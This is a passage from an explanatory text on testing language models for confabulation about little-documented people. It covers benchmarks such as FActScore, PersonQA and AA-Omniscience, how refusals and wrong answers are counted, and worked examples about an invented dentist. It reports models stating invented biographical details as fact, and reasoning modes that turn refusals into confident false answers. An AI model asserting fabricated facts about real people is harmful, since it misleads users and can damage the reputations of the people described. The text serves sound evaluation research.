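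A person's own testimony covers things no document mentions, but people forget dates and may deny true facts that embarrass them. Documents can correct some of this, and one audit of memoirs written by a model relies on a personal archive.

### When the record is silent

Suppose a model writes that Ekeland spent two years as a ship's doctor. The tester finds her in a professional register and in some newspaper articles, and none of them mentions a ship. The tester has failed to verify the claim but has not shown that it is false, because Ekeland may have worked on a ship without any journalist writing about it.

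Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how often this happens. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory, without web search. The first article was on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the model then wrote articles on the subjects linked in each one, until there were about a million. The subjects include people, places and organisations.

A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) extracts up to ten short claims from the article. A program then retrieves evidence using only the subject's name, so the article cannot influence what it finds. The judge labels each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient (the evidence does not settle it).

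Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 articles at random, and Wikipedia had an entry for 567 of the subjects. For those, an average of 68.4 per cent of the claims were supported, 1.2 per cent refuted and 30.5 per cent insufficient. A tester who counts every unsupported claim as false would report an error rate of almost 32 per cent, and one who sets the insufficient claims aside would report about 3 per cent. (The latter figure averages the rates of individual articles, so it does not follow directly from the first three.)

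The share of insufficient claims also rises with distance from the starting article. It was 4 per cent one link away from Vannevar Bush and 43 per cent six links away, while refuted claims stayed at 2 per cent or less at every distance. These figures include only subjects with a Wikipedia entry, so missing entries do not explain the increase. It probably occurs because the entries on more obscure subjects contain less information.

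These results do not establish whether the model knows about obscure subjects or invents details about them. *LLMpedia* interprets them as a coverage problem, in which the model asserts no more falsehoods about obscure subjects but the evidence does not cover what it knows. A model that confabulated freely about obscure people would also produce few refuted claims and many insufficient ones, because sources seldom list what a person did not do and so seldom contradict an invented detail. The project's later paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), is more careful in its abstract, which describes the insufficient claims as either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination and says that the evidence is not enough to distinguish them.

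A second record can settle some of the claims that the first leaves open. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six open. When the judge used a selected set of websites instead, it found support for five of those six. The conference is well documented, and a search for a dentist's early career would probably find much less. Of the 433 subjects in the random sample without a Wikipedia article, 122 had no usable evidence on the selected websites either. The published rates for this group, 57.6 per cent supported and 41.8 per cent insufficient, exclude those 122, which are likely to include the most obscure subjects. Some may not exist, since the project warns that its method can produce articles about imaginary subjects.

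The audit also checks only ten claims from each article. The articles average nearly 900 words, so an article whose ten sampled claims are all supported may still contain an invented claim elsewhere.

A tester can avoid claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts by writing the questions from the record. HalluLens does this with its 5,000 Wikipedia questions, each of which has a known answer, so Bang and colleagues can fairly count an unverifiable reply as a hallucination. But the test covers only what the record contains, so it misses anything else the model would have claimed in a free-form biography. A complete record also helps, because a missing entry then counts as evidence. If a country's register names every licensed dentist, a missing name is good evidence that the person isn't licensed there, while the lack of a newspaper article about the person's dental practice proves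 almost nothing.

### Finding people the model has probably not read about

If a person has no Wikipedia page, that is weak evidence that a model's training text doesn't mention them, because the text includes far more than Wikipedia. The direct method is to search the training text. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Confabulation* to find "hidden figures" in Black history, people whom the surviving public record largely omits.

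The source was the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. It includes letters, speeches, interviews and trial transcripts, and a sizeable part of it had never circulated widely. The model was OLMo-2, whose developers have published its training data.

The first stage of the audit checked for documents that were already in OLMo-2's training data. A program split each document into sentences, searched the entire training set for exact copies of each sentence, and added up the matches. The team marked a document as seen if the total reached 100. They removed all the documents marked as seen, which were 21 per cent of the total, along with folktales, stories and non-English texts.

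To test these labels, the team gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and had it continue each one. The continuations were closer to the real text for seen documents, with an average similarity of 0.301, than for unseen ones, with 0.278. The difference is statistically reliable but small. A randomly chosen seen document scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one about 57 per cent of the time.

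The 100-match threshold doesn't account for a document's length. A 20-sentence letter reproduced in full on four web pages gets only 80 matches and is treated as unseen. A long interview may reach 100 through stock sentences such as "Thank you very much", even if no page has copied it. This fits the paper's figures, in which the flagged documents are on average about three and a half times as long as the others and contain roughly half of the archive's text. The team says it set up the search to miss as little as possible, which is probably true for long documents.

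The second stage searched for names, because people in the remaining documents could still appear elsewhere in OLMo-2's training data. The team extracted up to 10,000 personal names from these documents and kept those that appeared in at least three documents but no more than 50 times in all. More frequent names almost always belonged to well-known people with Wikipedia pages, and names in fewer than three documents would offer too little material to reconstruct a life. A program then counted every occurrence of each name in the training data. Dropping names with 100 or more occurrences left 322. The team then removed duplicates and people mentioned only in passing by hand, and built timelines for the remaining 156.

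"Unseen" in this audit means fewer than 100 mentions, not zero. Marit Ekeland, whose name might be familiar to a model from twenty newspaper articles, would still count as unseen. Sui and colleagues describe their thresholds as intuitive cut-offs chosen empirically, and other researchers use different ones. Jung and Gonen, for example, set the ceiling for a rare item at 15. The 156 people are better described as little documented, since OLMo-2's training data may include a few true facts about some of them.

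Nobody outside the companies can repeat this audit for closed models such as GPT-5, whose training data is secret, or for the many models released with public weights but without their training text. Researchers have tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data, but Sui and colleagues cite later studies in which such methods often did no better than guessing. They also tested GPT-5 and other unaudited models on the same 156 people, but for those models the people's obscurity is an assumption. It is plausible for people from a largely offline archive, but much less so for people whose papers anyone can download.

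### People who share a name

A name search counts mentions of everyone with that name. An obscure woman called Mary Johnson would fail the 100-mention test because of all the other Mary Johnsons, so the sample probably contains too many people with unusual names. Short names also match parts of longer words, as "Ann" does in "Annex", so the team checked a sample of matches by eye. The search can also miss mentions, because a woman listed in the archive under her married name may be well covered in the training data under her maiden name.

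Namesakes can also corrupt the record. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) notes that major American credit agencies marked people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of people under government sanctions. In *LLMpedia*, if two subjects have exactly the same name, the program treats the second as a repeat of the first. It also searches for evidence by name alone, so it could retrieve a page about the wrong person and mark true claims as refuted. Sui and colleagues had a model extract events from their documents and told it to include only the intended person's events and, if in doubt, to say so and lower its confidence rating.

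If a model describes Ekeland with the career of another Marit Ekeland, it has simply mixed up two people, but a tester who doesn't know about the other woman will record a confabulation. The tester can prevent some of these mistakes by searching for namesakes before the test. Adding a profession, a town and a birth year to the question also singles out one person, but it gives the model true details to build on.

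## Sorting answers into refusals, simple errors and confabulations

Once the tester has a person and a record, the simplest test is a direct question with a short answer, such as the year someone opened a business. Most benchmarks count right answers, wrong answers and refusals. To tell confabulations from simple errors, the tester must also look at how the model worded each wrong answer and whether that answer has a likely source.

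### A procedure for one answer

The tester can classify an answer in four steps, stopping as soon as one of them gives a verdict.

1. Look for an answer. If the response contains no specific answer to the question, it is a refusal.
2. Compare the answer with the record. If they match, the answer is correct. If the answer is accurate but less precise than the question requires, it is partly correct. If the record does not cover the point, the result is a verification failure, which the tester keeps apart from the wrong answers.
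3. If the answer conflicts with the record, look for expressed doubt. A wrong answer that comes with "I'm not sure" or "possibly" is a hedged error.
4. Search for a source of the wrong answer, such as a misprint or a namesake. If there is one, the answer is a simple error. If a reasonable search finds none, it is a confabulation.

Confabulations often contain details that nobody asked for, but such details are only supporting evidence that an answer is a confabulation. Copilot's description of the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a criminal was a striking story with an obvious source. DeepSeek-V3 gave three bare dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, with no apparent source.

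The search for a source is the least reliable step. Finding one is good evidence of a simple error, but failing to find one proves little, especially when the developer keeps its training data secret. A more thorough search can only move answers out of the confabulation group, so the tester should treat the number left there as an upper limit. The tester also has to repeat the question to learn whether the model would repeat the error. A single answer doesn't show whether the person was unknown to the model either, which is a condition of the definition by Ardoin and colleagues.

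Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar use a looser definition that is easier to apply. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, they count an output as confabulation if it presents unsupported, fabricated or misleading information as fact. Like the definition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, theirs covers errors copied from a newspaper but not hedged answers.

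### Five answers about a dentist

Suppose a business register shows that Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist in Bodø, opened her practice in 2011, and one newspaper article misprints the year as 2001. A tester asks what year she opened it.

| Answer | What the tester finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no reliable information about Marit Ekeland." | no year | refusal |
| "She opened it in the early 2010s." | accurate, but not a year | partly correct |
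| "She opened it in 2001." | wrong, no doubt expressed, matches the misprint | simple error |
| "I'm not certain, but it may have been 2008." | wrong, doubt expressed | hedged error |
| "She opened it in 2014, after two years as a ship's doctor, with a loan from an uncle in Tromsø." | wrong, no doubt expressed, no source, unrequested details | confabulation |

Researchers disagree about how to classify a wrong answer that is hedged. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses the verdict "not attempted" only when a response gives no answer. Under that rule, "it may have been 2008" would presumably count as incorrect if the year is wrong. The scheme from Kim and colleagues (2026) would instead classify it as expressed uncertainty. Both choices are defensible, because the reader gets a wrong year and a warning about it. If the tester reports hedged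 errors separately, other people can add them to whichever group they prefer.

Testers need a rule for grading partly correct answers before the test begins, because a judge who decides case by case may well be more generous to some models than others. One question used by Jackson and colleagues asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and they grade "25" as partly correct. For Ekeland, the tester has to decide whether "the early 2010s" is close enough.

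The procedure also checks only the fact the question asked for. If the model had answered "2011, after two years as a ship's doctor", the answer would have been marked correct even though the model had invented the job. A tester can only catch this by scoring each claim in the response.

### Four rates from one set of counts

Suppose a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect answers and refuses $a$ questions, for a total of $N = c + p + i + a$. Testers calculate at least four different rates from these counts. The table shows these rates for two imaginary models, each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and refuses 10, while Model B gets 30 right and 35 wrong and refuses 35.

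| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c/N$ | 60% | 30% |
| Share of wrong answers | $i/N$ | 30% | 35% |
| Accuracy among attempts | $c/(c+p+i)$ | 67% | 46% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct | $i/(p+i+a)$ | 75% | 50% |

Model A is better on the first three measures but looks much worse on the last, although it gives fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues call this last measure the *hallucination rate*, so a journalist could truthfully write in a headline that Model A has the higher hallucination rate.

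The two ways of counting wrong answers are linked by a simple equation:

$$\text{share of wrong answers} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

The share of wrong answers is how often a user who asks a typical question from the test gets a falsehood. The hallucination rate is how often the model gives a falsehood when it does not give the right answer. Model A does not give the right answer to 75 per cent of the questions and has a hallucination rate of 40 per cent, so its share of wrong answers is 30 per cent. For Model B the figures are 50 per cent and 70 per cent, which makes its share 35 per cent. The two measures are equal for invented people, because no answer about them can be correct, and nearly equal for private people, about whom a model can seldom be right.

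The hallucination rate can rise as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose that, after further training, Model A answers its ten refused questions correctly and makes no new errors. It now has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate has risen from 75 to 100 per cent. Comparing models by this rate also means comparing them on different questions. Model A's original rate covers the 40 questions it did not get right, which probably include the hardest in the test, while Model B's covers 70.

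Real models can differ just as much. In the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues quote in their blog post, GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini have almost the same accuracy, at 22 and 24 per cent. But GPT-5-thinking-mini gets 26 per cent of the questions wrong and o4-mini gets 75 per cent wrong, so their hallucination rates are 33 and 99 per cent.

None of these measures is a confabulation rate, because $i$ includes simple errors and, under most grading rules, hedged wrong answers. A tester who has classified every wrong answer can replace $i$ with the number of confabulations. If 12 of Model A's 30 wrong answers have a source and another 6 are hedged, the remaining 12 are confabulations, which make up 12 per cent of all responses and 30 per cent of those that are not correct. Published benchmarks rarely separate confabulations from other wrong answers, so their hallucination rates are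 best read as rates of wrong answers.

### OpenAI's questions about people

PersonQA is one of the few published tests that ask direct questions about people. OpenAI published its results in system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, meant to elicit hallucinations.

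The software developer Simon Willison reprinted the results in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* and noted that OpenAI had published no further details of the test, so outsiders cannot tell how famous the people are or how the graders treat a hedge or a partly right answer. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI. The other three are calculated from them, assuming both published rates are shares of all questions.

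| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (OpenAI's) | Neither | Accuracy among attempts | Wrong answers as a share of all that are not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% | 75% |

Both rates are probably shares of all questions, with refusals making up most of the remainder. OpenAI writes that PersonQA measures accuracy "on attempted answers", but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they should add up to roughly 100 per cent, and for o1 they add up to only 63.

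On that reading, o3 had more right answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones, because it left far fewer questions unanswered. The table also contains a real case of the reversal. o3 gave wrong answers less often than o4-mini (33 against 48 per cent), but wrong answers made up a larger share of the questions it did not get right (80 against 75 per cent). Which of the two has the higher "hallucination rate" therefore depends on the definition.

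These figures are now dated, and the hallucination sections of OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 system cards from the summer of 2026 do not use PersonQA. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one.

The August card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), adds a set of factual questions typical of ChatGPT use and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial ones. A judge model with web access looks for errors, and the card reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60 per cent lower than those of the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI chose the prompts because they are hard, and warns that the results do not show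 how often ChatGPT makes errors in normal use.

These tests are closer to what users do, but they are less informative about obscure people. They mix questions about people with other questions, and the cards report no refusal rate alongside them, so readers cannot tell from the cards whether GPT-5.6 answers questions about unfamiliar people more or less often than o3 did.

### The AA-Omniscience figures

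Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes current figures that account for refusals. In its AA-Omniscience test, the model has no web access or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A judge model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions.

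Jackson and colleagues reported the first results in November 2025, on 6,000 questions. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

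Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. The test now has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with those from the first version.

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a different leader for each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 per cent.

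The remaining figures for two of these models follow from the equation above, apart from small rounding errors:

| Model | Main score | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. In the same situation, Carbon usually refuses or gives a partial answer. That difference matters more than the difference in accuracy for somebody like Holmen, about whom neither model is likely to have much information. The maker of the most accurate model could still reasonably reply that its model is more useful for questions about well-documented subjects.

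As in HalluLens, a model can get a low rate by seldom answering. On 5 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in the listing for the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Argon's accuracy must also be below 50 per cent, because otherwise its main score would have put it in the top three.

These questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, and are not about people. The answer to one is the type of error a particular JavaScript command produces, and the answer to another is a Privy Council case from 2020. Each has one exact answer in an authoritative source, unlike most questions about a private life. The instruction to abstain when unsure probably also makes the rates lower than in ordinary use, since most people who type a name into a chatbot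 give no such instruction. Current models differ greatly in how often they guess on these questions, but the figures do not give a rate for biographies.

### A clinical typology as three measurements

*The Character of Confabulation*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to automate the last part of the procedure, recognizing confabulation from the way a model answers. It starts from Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous confabulation, which it describes as confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked confabulation, which it describes as a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. The researchers turned three features of this description into numbers.

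The first number is token-level entropy, which stands for confidence. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for the next token $k$, the entropy at each step is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If two tokens have a probability of 50 per cent each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, it is about 0.08 bits. Low entropy therefore means that the model gave one token most of the probability. It can differ from the confidence that the text expresses. A model can write "I'm not sure" with low entropy, and entropy can be high when two phrasings of the same fact are about equally likely.

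An elaboration ratio measures how much story surrounds the answer. "2014" would have a low value, and the sentence with the ship and the uncle a high one. The third number is the gap between the confidence the model reports when asked and its actual confidence. It is a proxy for what clinicians call failed self-monitoring, the patient's inability to notice that a memory is false.

The researchers applied these measurements to 200 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small public model, to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model is a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and they ran it with this reasoning switched on and off. They used the measurements to sort the responses into six categories.

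| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17% | 3% |
| Refused | 0% | 69% |
| Confabulated | 66% (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked) | not reported |

With reasoning on, the model attempted every question, and its accuracy rose by 14 points. Accuracy among attempts also rose, from about 10 to 17 per cent, so reasoning may have helped a little on the questions it tried. But the model had mostly refused before, and now it mostly gave false answers, because it no longer declined questions it couldn't answer. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would record an improvement and miss this change.

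To check the categories, the researchers labelled 50 responses by hand and compared the results using Cohen's kappa. This measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.71, which it calls substantial agreement. If all six categories were equally common, chance would produce one match in six, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean about 38 of the 50 labels matched. With so few examples, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.57 and 0.85.

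The shift from refusals to wrong answers is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but it may be specific to this model. The model has 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots, and it got at most 17 per cent of the questions right. DeepSeek also trained it to reason before answering, so the 69 per cent refusal rate may partly reflect the unusual state it is in when reasoning is switched off. The result does not show that reasoning makes larger models confabulate more, although o3's results on PersonQA suggest that a gain in accuracy can come with more false answers in larger models too.

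The labels are harder to accept than the shift. Every response in this study answers a question, so all the confabulations were provoked by the clinical definition. The 29 per cent that the study calls spontaneous are only more confident and more elaborate. The three measurements also don't check whether an answer has a source, so the study might well label a fluent, detailed and confident trivia answer a confabulation even if the model learned it from a mistaken web page.

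The study claims only that its categories name a change that benchmark totals hide, not that they reveal a failure that benchmarks miss. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would have shown most of that change. The three measurements also sort the wrong answers by style, but the value of that depends on whether style is a good guide to which answers were invented.

### Whether storytelling gives a confabulation away

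If false answers about people read more like stories than true ones do, a tester might hope to pick them out with a narrativity score, which measures how much a text reads like a story. Sui and colleagues have the most data on this, from the three collections in which hallucinated responses had higher average scores than true ones. Their scores range from 0 to 1 and come from a small language model that they trained on Reddit posts labelled as stories or non-stories.

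The averages are too close together for that. The table shows the gap between the average scores of hallucinated and true responses in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The last column estimates how often a randomly chosen hallucinated response would score higher than a randomly chosen true one, if the scores followed a bell curve. Chance alone would give 50 per cent.

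| Collection | Gap in standard deviations | Hallucinated response scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.56 | 65% |
| BEGIN | 0.52 | 64% |
| HaluEval | 0.11 | 53% |

In HaluEval, the collection with false responses from ChatGPT, the score is almost useless for telling hallucinated responses from true ones. Half of the hallucinated responses score above 0.669, but so do nearly half of the true ones, whose median is 0.664. The top quarter of true responses even starts slightly higher than the top quarter of hallucinated ones, at 0.768 compared with 0.759.

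The score works somewhat better on FaithDial, where a cut-off of 0.640 flags half of the hallucinated responses and a little over a quarter of the true ones. But FaithDial's responses are human-written, and BEGIN mixes human responses with some from GPT-2 and other early models.

Sui and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts the hallucination label from the narrativity score, using 43,842 responses. The link is highly significant, which with so many responses means only that it is very unlikely to be zero. If $x$ is the score, the predicted probability of a hallucination is

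$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.368 + 0.631x)}}$$

The formula gives a 59 per cent probability of hallucination for a response with no trace of a story and 73 per cent for one with the highest possible score. Using it to classify single responses, with the usual cut-off at 50 per cent, would therefore label every one a hallucination. Even the lowest probability is high because about two thirds of the responses in the data were labelled as full or partial hallucinations.

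The score would probably be even less useful for biographies, because a life told in order is already a story. A classifier that scores only the text also cannot detect whether the events happened. It would give the sentence about Ekeland's two years as a ship's doctor the same score if she had really been one.

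## Scoring a free-form biography claim by claim

A direct question tests one fact, but a biography written by a chatbot may contain thirty or forty claims, some true and some invented. Grading the whole biography as right or wrong would not show how many are true. Testers therefore split it into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculate its *factual precision*, the share of those claims that the record supports.

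### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this idea into a procedure that researchers still use:

1. Ask the model, "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name.
2. Set the response aside if the model declines to answer.
3. Split the text into sentences, and have a language model split each sentence into atomic claims.
4. For each claim, retrieve the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
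5. Show a judge model the passages, the claim and the words "True or False?", and count the claim as supported if the reply is "True".
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims, and average the result over the biographies that the model wrote.

For a biography $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

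The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The score of a model $M$ is the average of $f$ over the prompts $x$ that it responds to:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

Suppose a tester has a one-page profile of Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist, which states that she went straight from university to her own practice. A model writes: "Marit Ekeland is a Norwegian dentist who lives in Bodø. She studied dentistry in Bergen and then spent two years as a ship's doctor. In 2011 she opened her own practice. She has spoken to newspapers about fluoride in drinking water, and she has two children."

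| | Claim | Profile | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ekeland is Norwegian | confirms it | 1 |
| 2 | Ekeland is a dentist | confirms it | 1 |
| 3 | Ekeland lives in Bodø | confirms it | 1 |
| 4 | Ekeland studied dentistry in Bergen | confirms it | 1 |
| 5 | Ekeland opened her own practice | confirms it | 1 |
| 6 | Ekeland opened her own practice in 2011 | confirms it | 1 |
| 7 | Ekeland has spoken to newspapers | confirms it | 1 |
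| 8 | Ekeland has spoken to newspapers about fluoride | confirms it | 1 |
| 9 | Ekeland was a ship's doctor for two years | contradicts it | 0 |
| 10 | Ekeland has two children | is silent | 0 |

The biography scores 80 per cent. FActScore treats the claim that the record contradicts the same as the claim that the record does not mention. If the model also scores 60 and 40 per cent on two other people and declines to write about a fourth, its FActScore is 60 per cent, because the average excludes refusals.

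This definition does not penalise short answers. A model that wrote only "Marit Ekeland is a dentist" would score 100 per cent. Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Other testers add a length penalty or a recall term.

The prompt can also change the score. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the FActScore names but asks for a concise biography with one fact per sentence and tells the model to leave out anything it is unsure of. A model that follows these instructions will probably write fewer and safer claims, so its score is not comparable with one from the plain prompt.

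The formula also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim. This mostly holds for biographies. When Min and colleagues had two people label the same claims, the two labellers agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of them, depending on which model wrote the biographies. They disagreed, for example, on whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", because he had produced one music video.

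### The original results

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly across five levels of fame and four world regions. They measured fame by the number of Wikipedia mentions of a person or views of their page, whichever was larger. The least famous group had fewer than 100 by this measure, and the most famous had at least 100,000. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled every claim, for about $4 per biography.

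They tested the versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT available at the time, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering. The last row of the table is calculated from the published share of each label.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Claims per biography | 26 | 35 | 41 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
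| FActScore without irrelevant claims | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |

The fact-checkers marked a claim as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or only elaborated on an unsupported claim. For instance, if a model invents a role in a television show, the claim that the show exists is irrelevant. According to the paper, such claims should be removed from the biography, but its published scores match the share of claims given each label only if irrelevant claims stay in the total and count as failures. This lowers PerplexityAI's score the most, because it often copied search results about other things.

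ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the most famous people to 16 per cent for the rarest. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web. These drops fit the statistical explanation of invention, but they do not establish what happens with completely unknown people, because every subject had a Wikipedia page and the score leaves out refusals.

Some true claims about rare people may have been missing from Wikipedia. To estimate how many, the team took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rare or very rare people and searched the whole web for support. They found it for only three, including the title of a memoir. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore explain a small part of the low scores, although some true details may not be on the web either.

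For all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues say this is likely because biographies usually open with facts that the training text repeats often, such as nationality and profession, and because an early error can lead to further errors. A test with short answers wouldn't detect this decline.

### What the GPT-5 figures measure

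OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more recent results on FActScore's prompts, but OpenAI replaced the rest of the procedure. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 lists the claims that are relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3 then checks them in batches of ten by searching the web, and marks each one true, false or unsure. The card reports the results as an error rate.

OpenAI published the rates as bar charts and wrote that gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three prompt sets, with and without browsing. In the chart without browsing, only one way of matching the bars to the two models fits that statement, and it gives error rates on biographies of 3.7 per cent for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2 per cent for o3. In the chart with browsing, more than one way fits, but Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* names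 the two models and gives 1.0 per cent for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7 per cent for o3. The remaining rows follow the order of the charts' legends and are less certain.

| Model | Errors without browsing | Errors with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | not shown |
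| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not shown |

Web search removed most of the errors for every model with results both with and without it. If the legend order is right, o3 made over four times as many errors per claim as the older GPT-4o when neither could search. Part of that difference could come from how much each model wrote or how often it declined, but OpenAI reports neither for these biographies.

gpt-5-thinking's 3.7 per cent is not comparable with the 42 per cent of ChatGPT's claims that earned no credit in 2023. The 2023 test counted a claim as a failure if Wikipedia did not support it, whereas OpenAI left out irrelevant claims and counted errors found with a web search. The choice of evidence can change even a single model's score considerably. In *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one small model's biographies scored 54.0 per cent against Wikipedia and 61.7 per cent under a method that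 used web search and some extra processing.

A low error rate per claim can still leave most biographies with an error. If each claim has probability $e$ of being wrong, and errors are independent, a biography of $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. For 40 claims, this is 78 per cent at an error rate of 3.7 per cent, and 33 per cent at 1.0 per cent. Real errors probably cluster in the biographies of obscure people, so these figures would be too low for them and too high for everyone else.

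OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how per-claim and per-response scores can differ. On ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims in each one. The card's section on hallucinations has no biography test.

The newest independent results on biographies concern smaller models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual. In one reproduction, a model with 70 billion weights scored 54.2 per cent on FActScore, above the 47.9 per cent its developers had published, though with a different judge model. The team also applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the results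 partly on 495 FActScore biography prompts. With few exceptions, the trained models did not do significantly better than the original. The choice of evidence, judge model and recall formula changed the scores more than any training method did.

### Splitting the text into claims

People and programs differ in how they apply the rule of one piece of information per claim. When Min and colleagues gave human annotators claims that InstructGPT had extracted, the annotators split them further in 18 per cent of cases and merged them in 34 per cent.

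In the biography of Ekeland, "spent two years as a ship's doctor" counts as one claim. A finer splitter could divide it into three: she worked on a ship, she worked there as a doctor, and the job lasted two years. The biography would then have eight supported claims out of twelve and score 67 per cent instead of 80. An elaborate invention therefore lowers a model's score more under a fine split than under a coarse one.

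Each claim must also make sense on its own. A judge model given only "She opened it in 2011" cannot check it, so the splitter should write out who opened what. *DnDScore* (2024), which compares ways of doing this, found that claims with added context repeat more of each other's information. The splitter can also add details that the original text doesn't contain. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by testing whether the original sentence implies the claim.

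For a test of confabulation, the splitter must keep any expression of doubt. If it shortens "she may have worked at sea" to "she worked at sea", the tester will mistake a hedged error for a confident one.

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, show how far scores can move when other programs do the splitting and judging. They rescored the original biographies with open models and set the results beside two versions published in 2023:

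| Splitter | Judge | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | ChatGPT | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| InstructGPT | LLaMA and a second automatic check | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| Olmo | Gemma | 50.1% | 46.5% |

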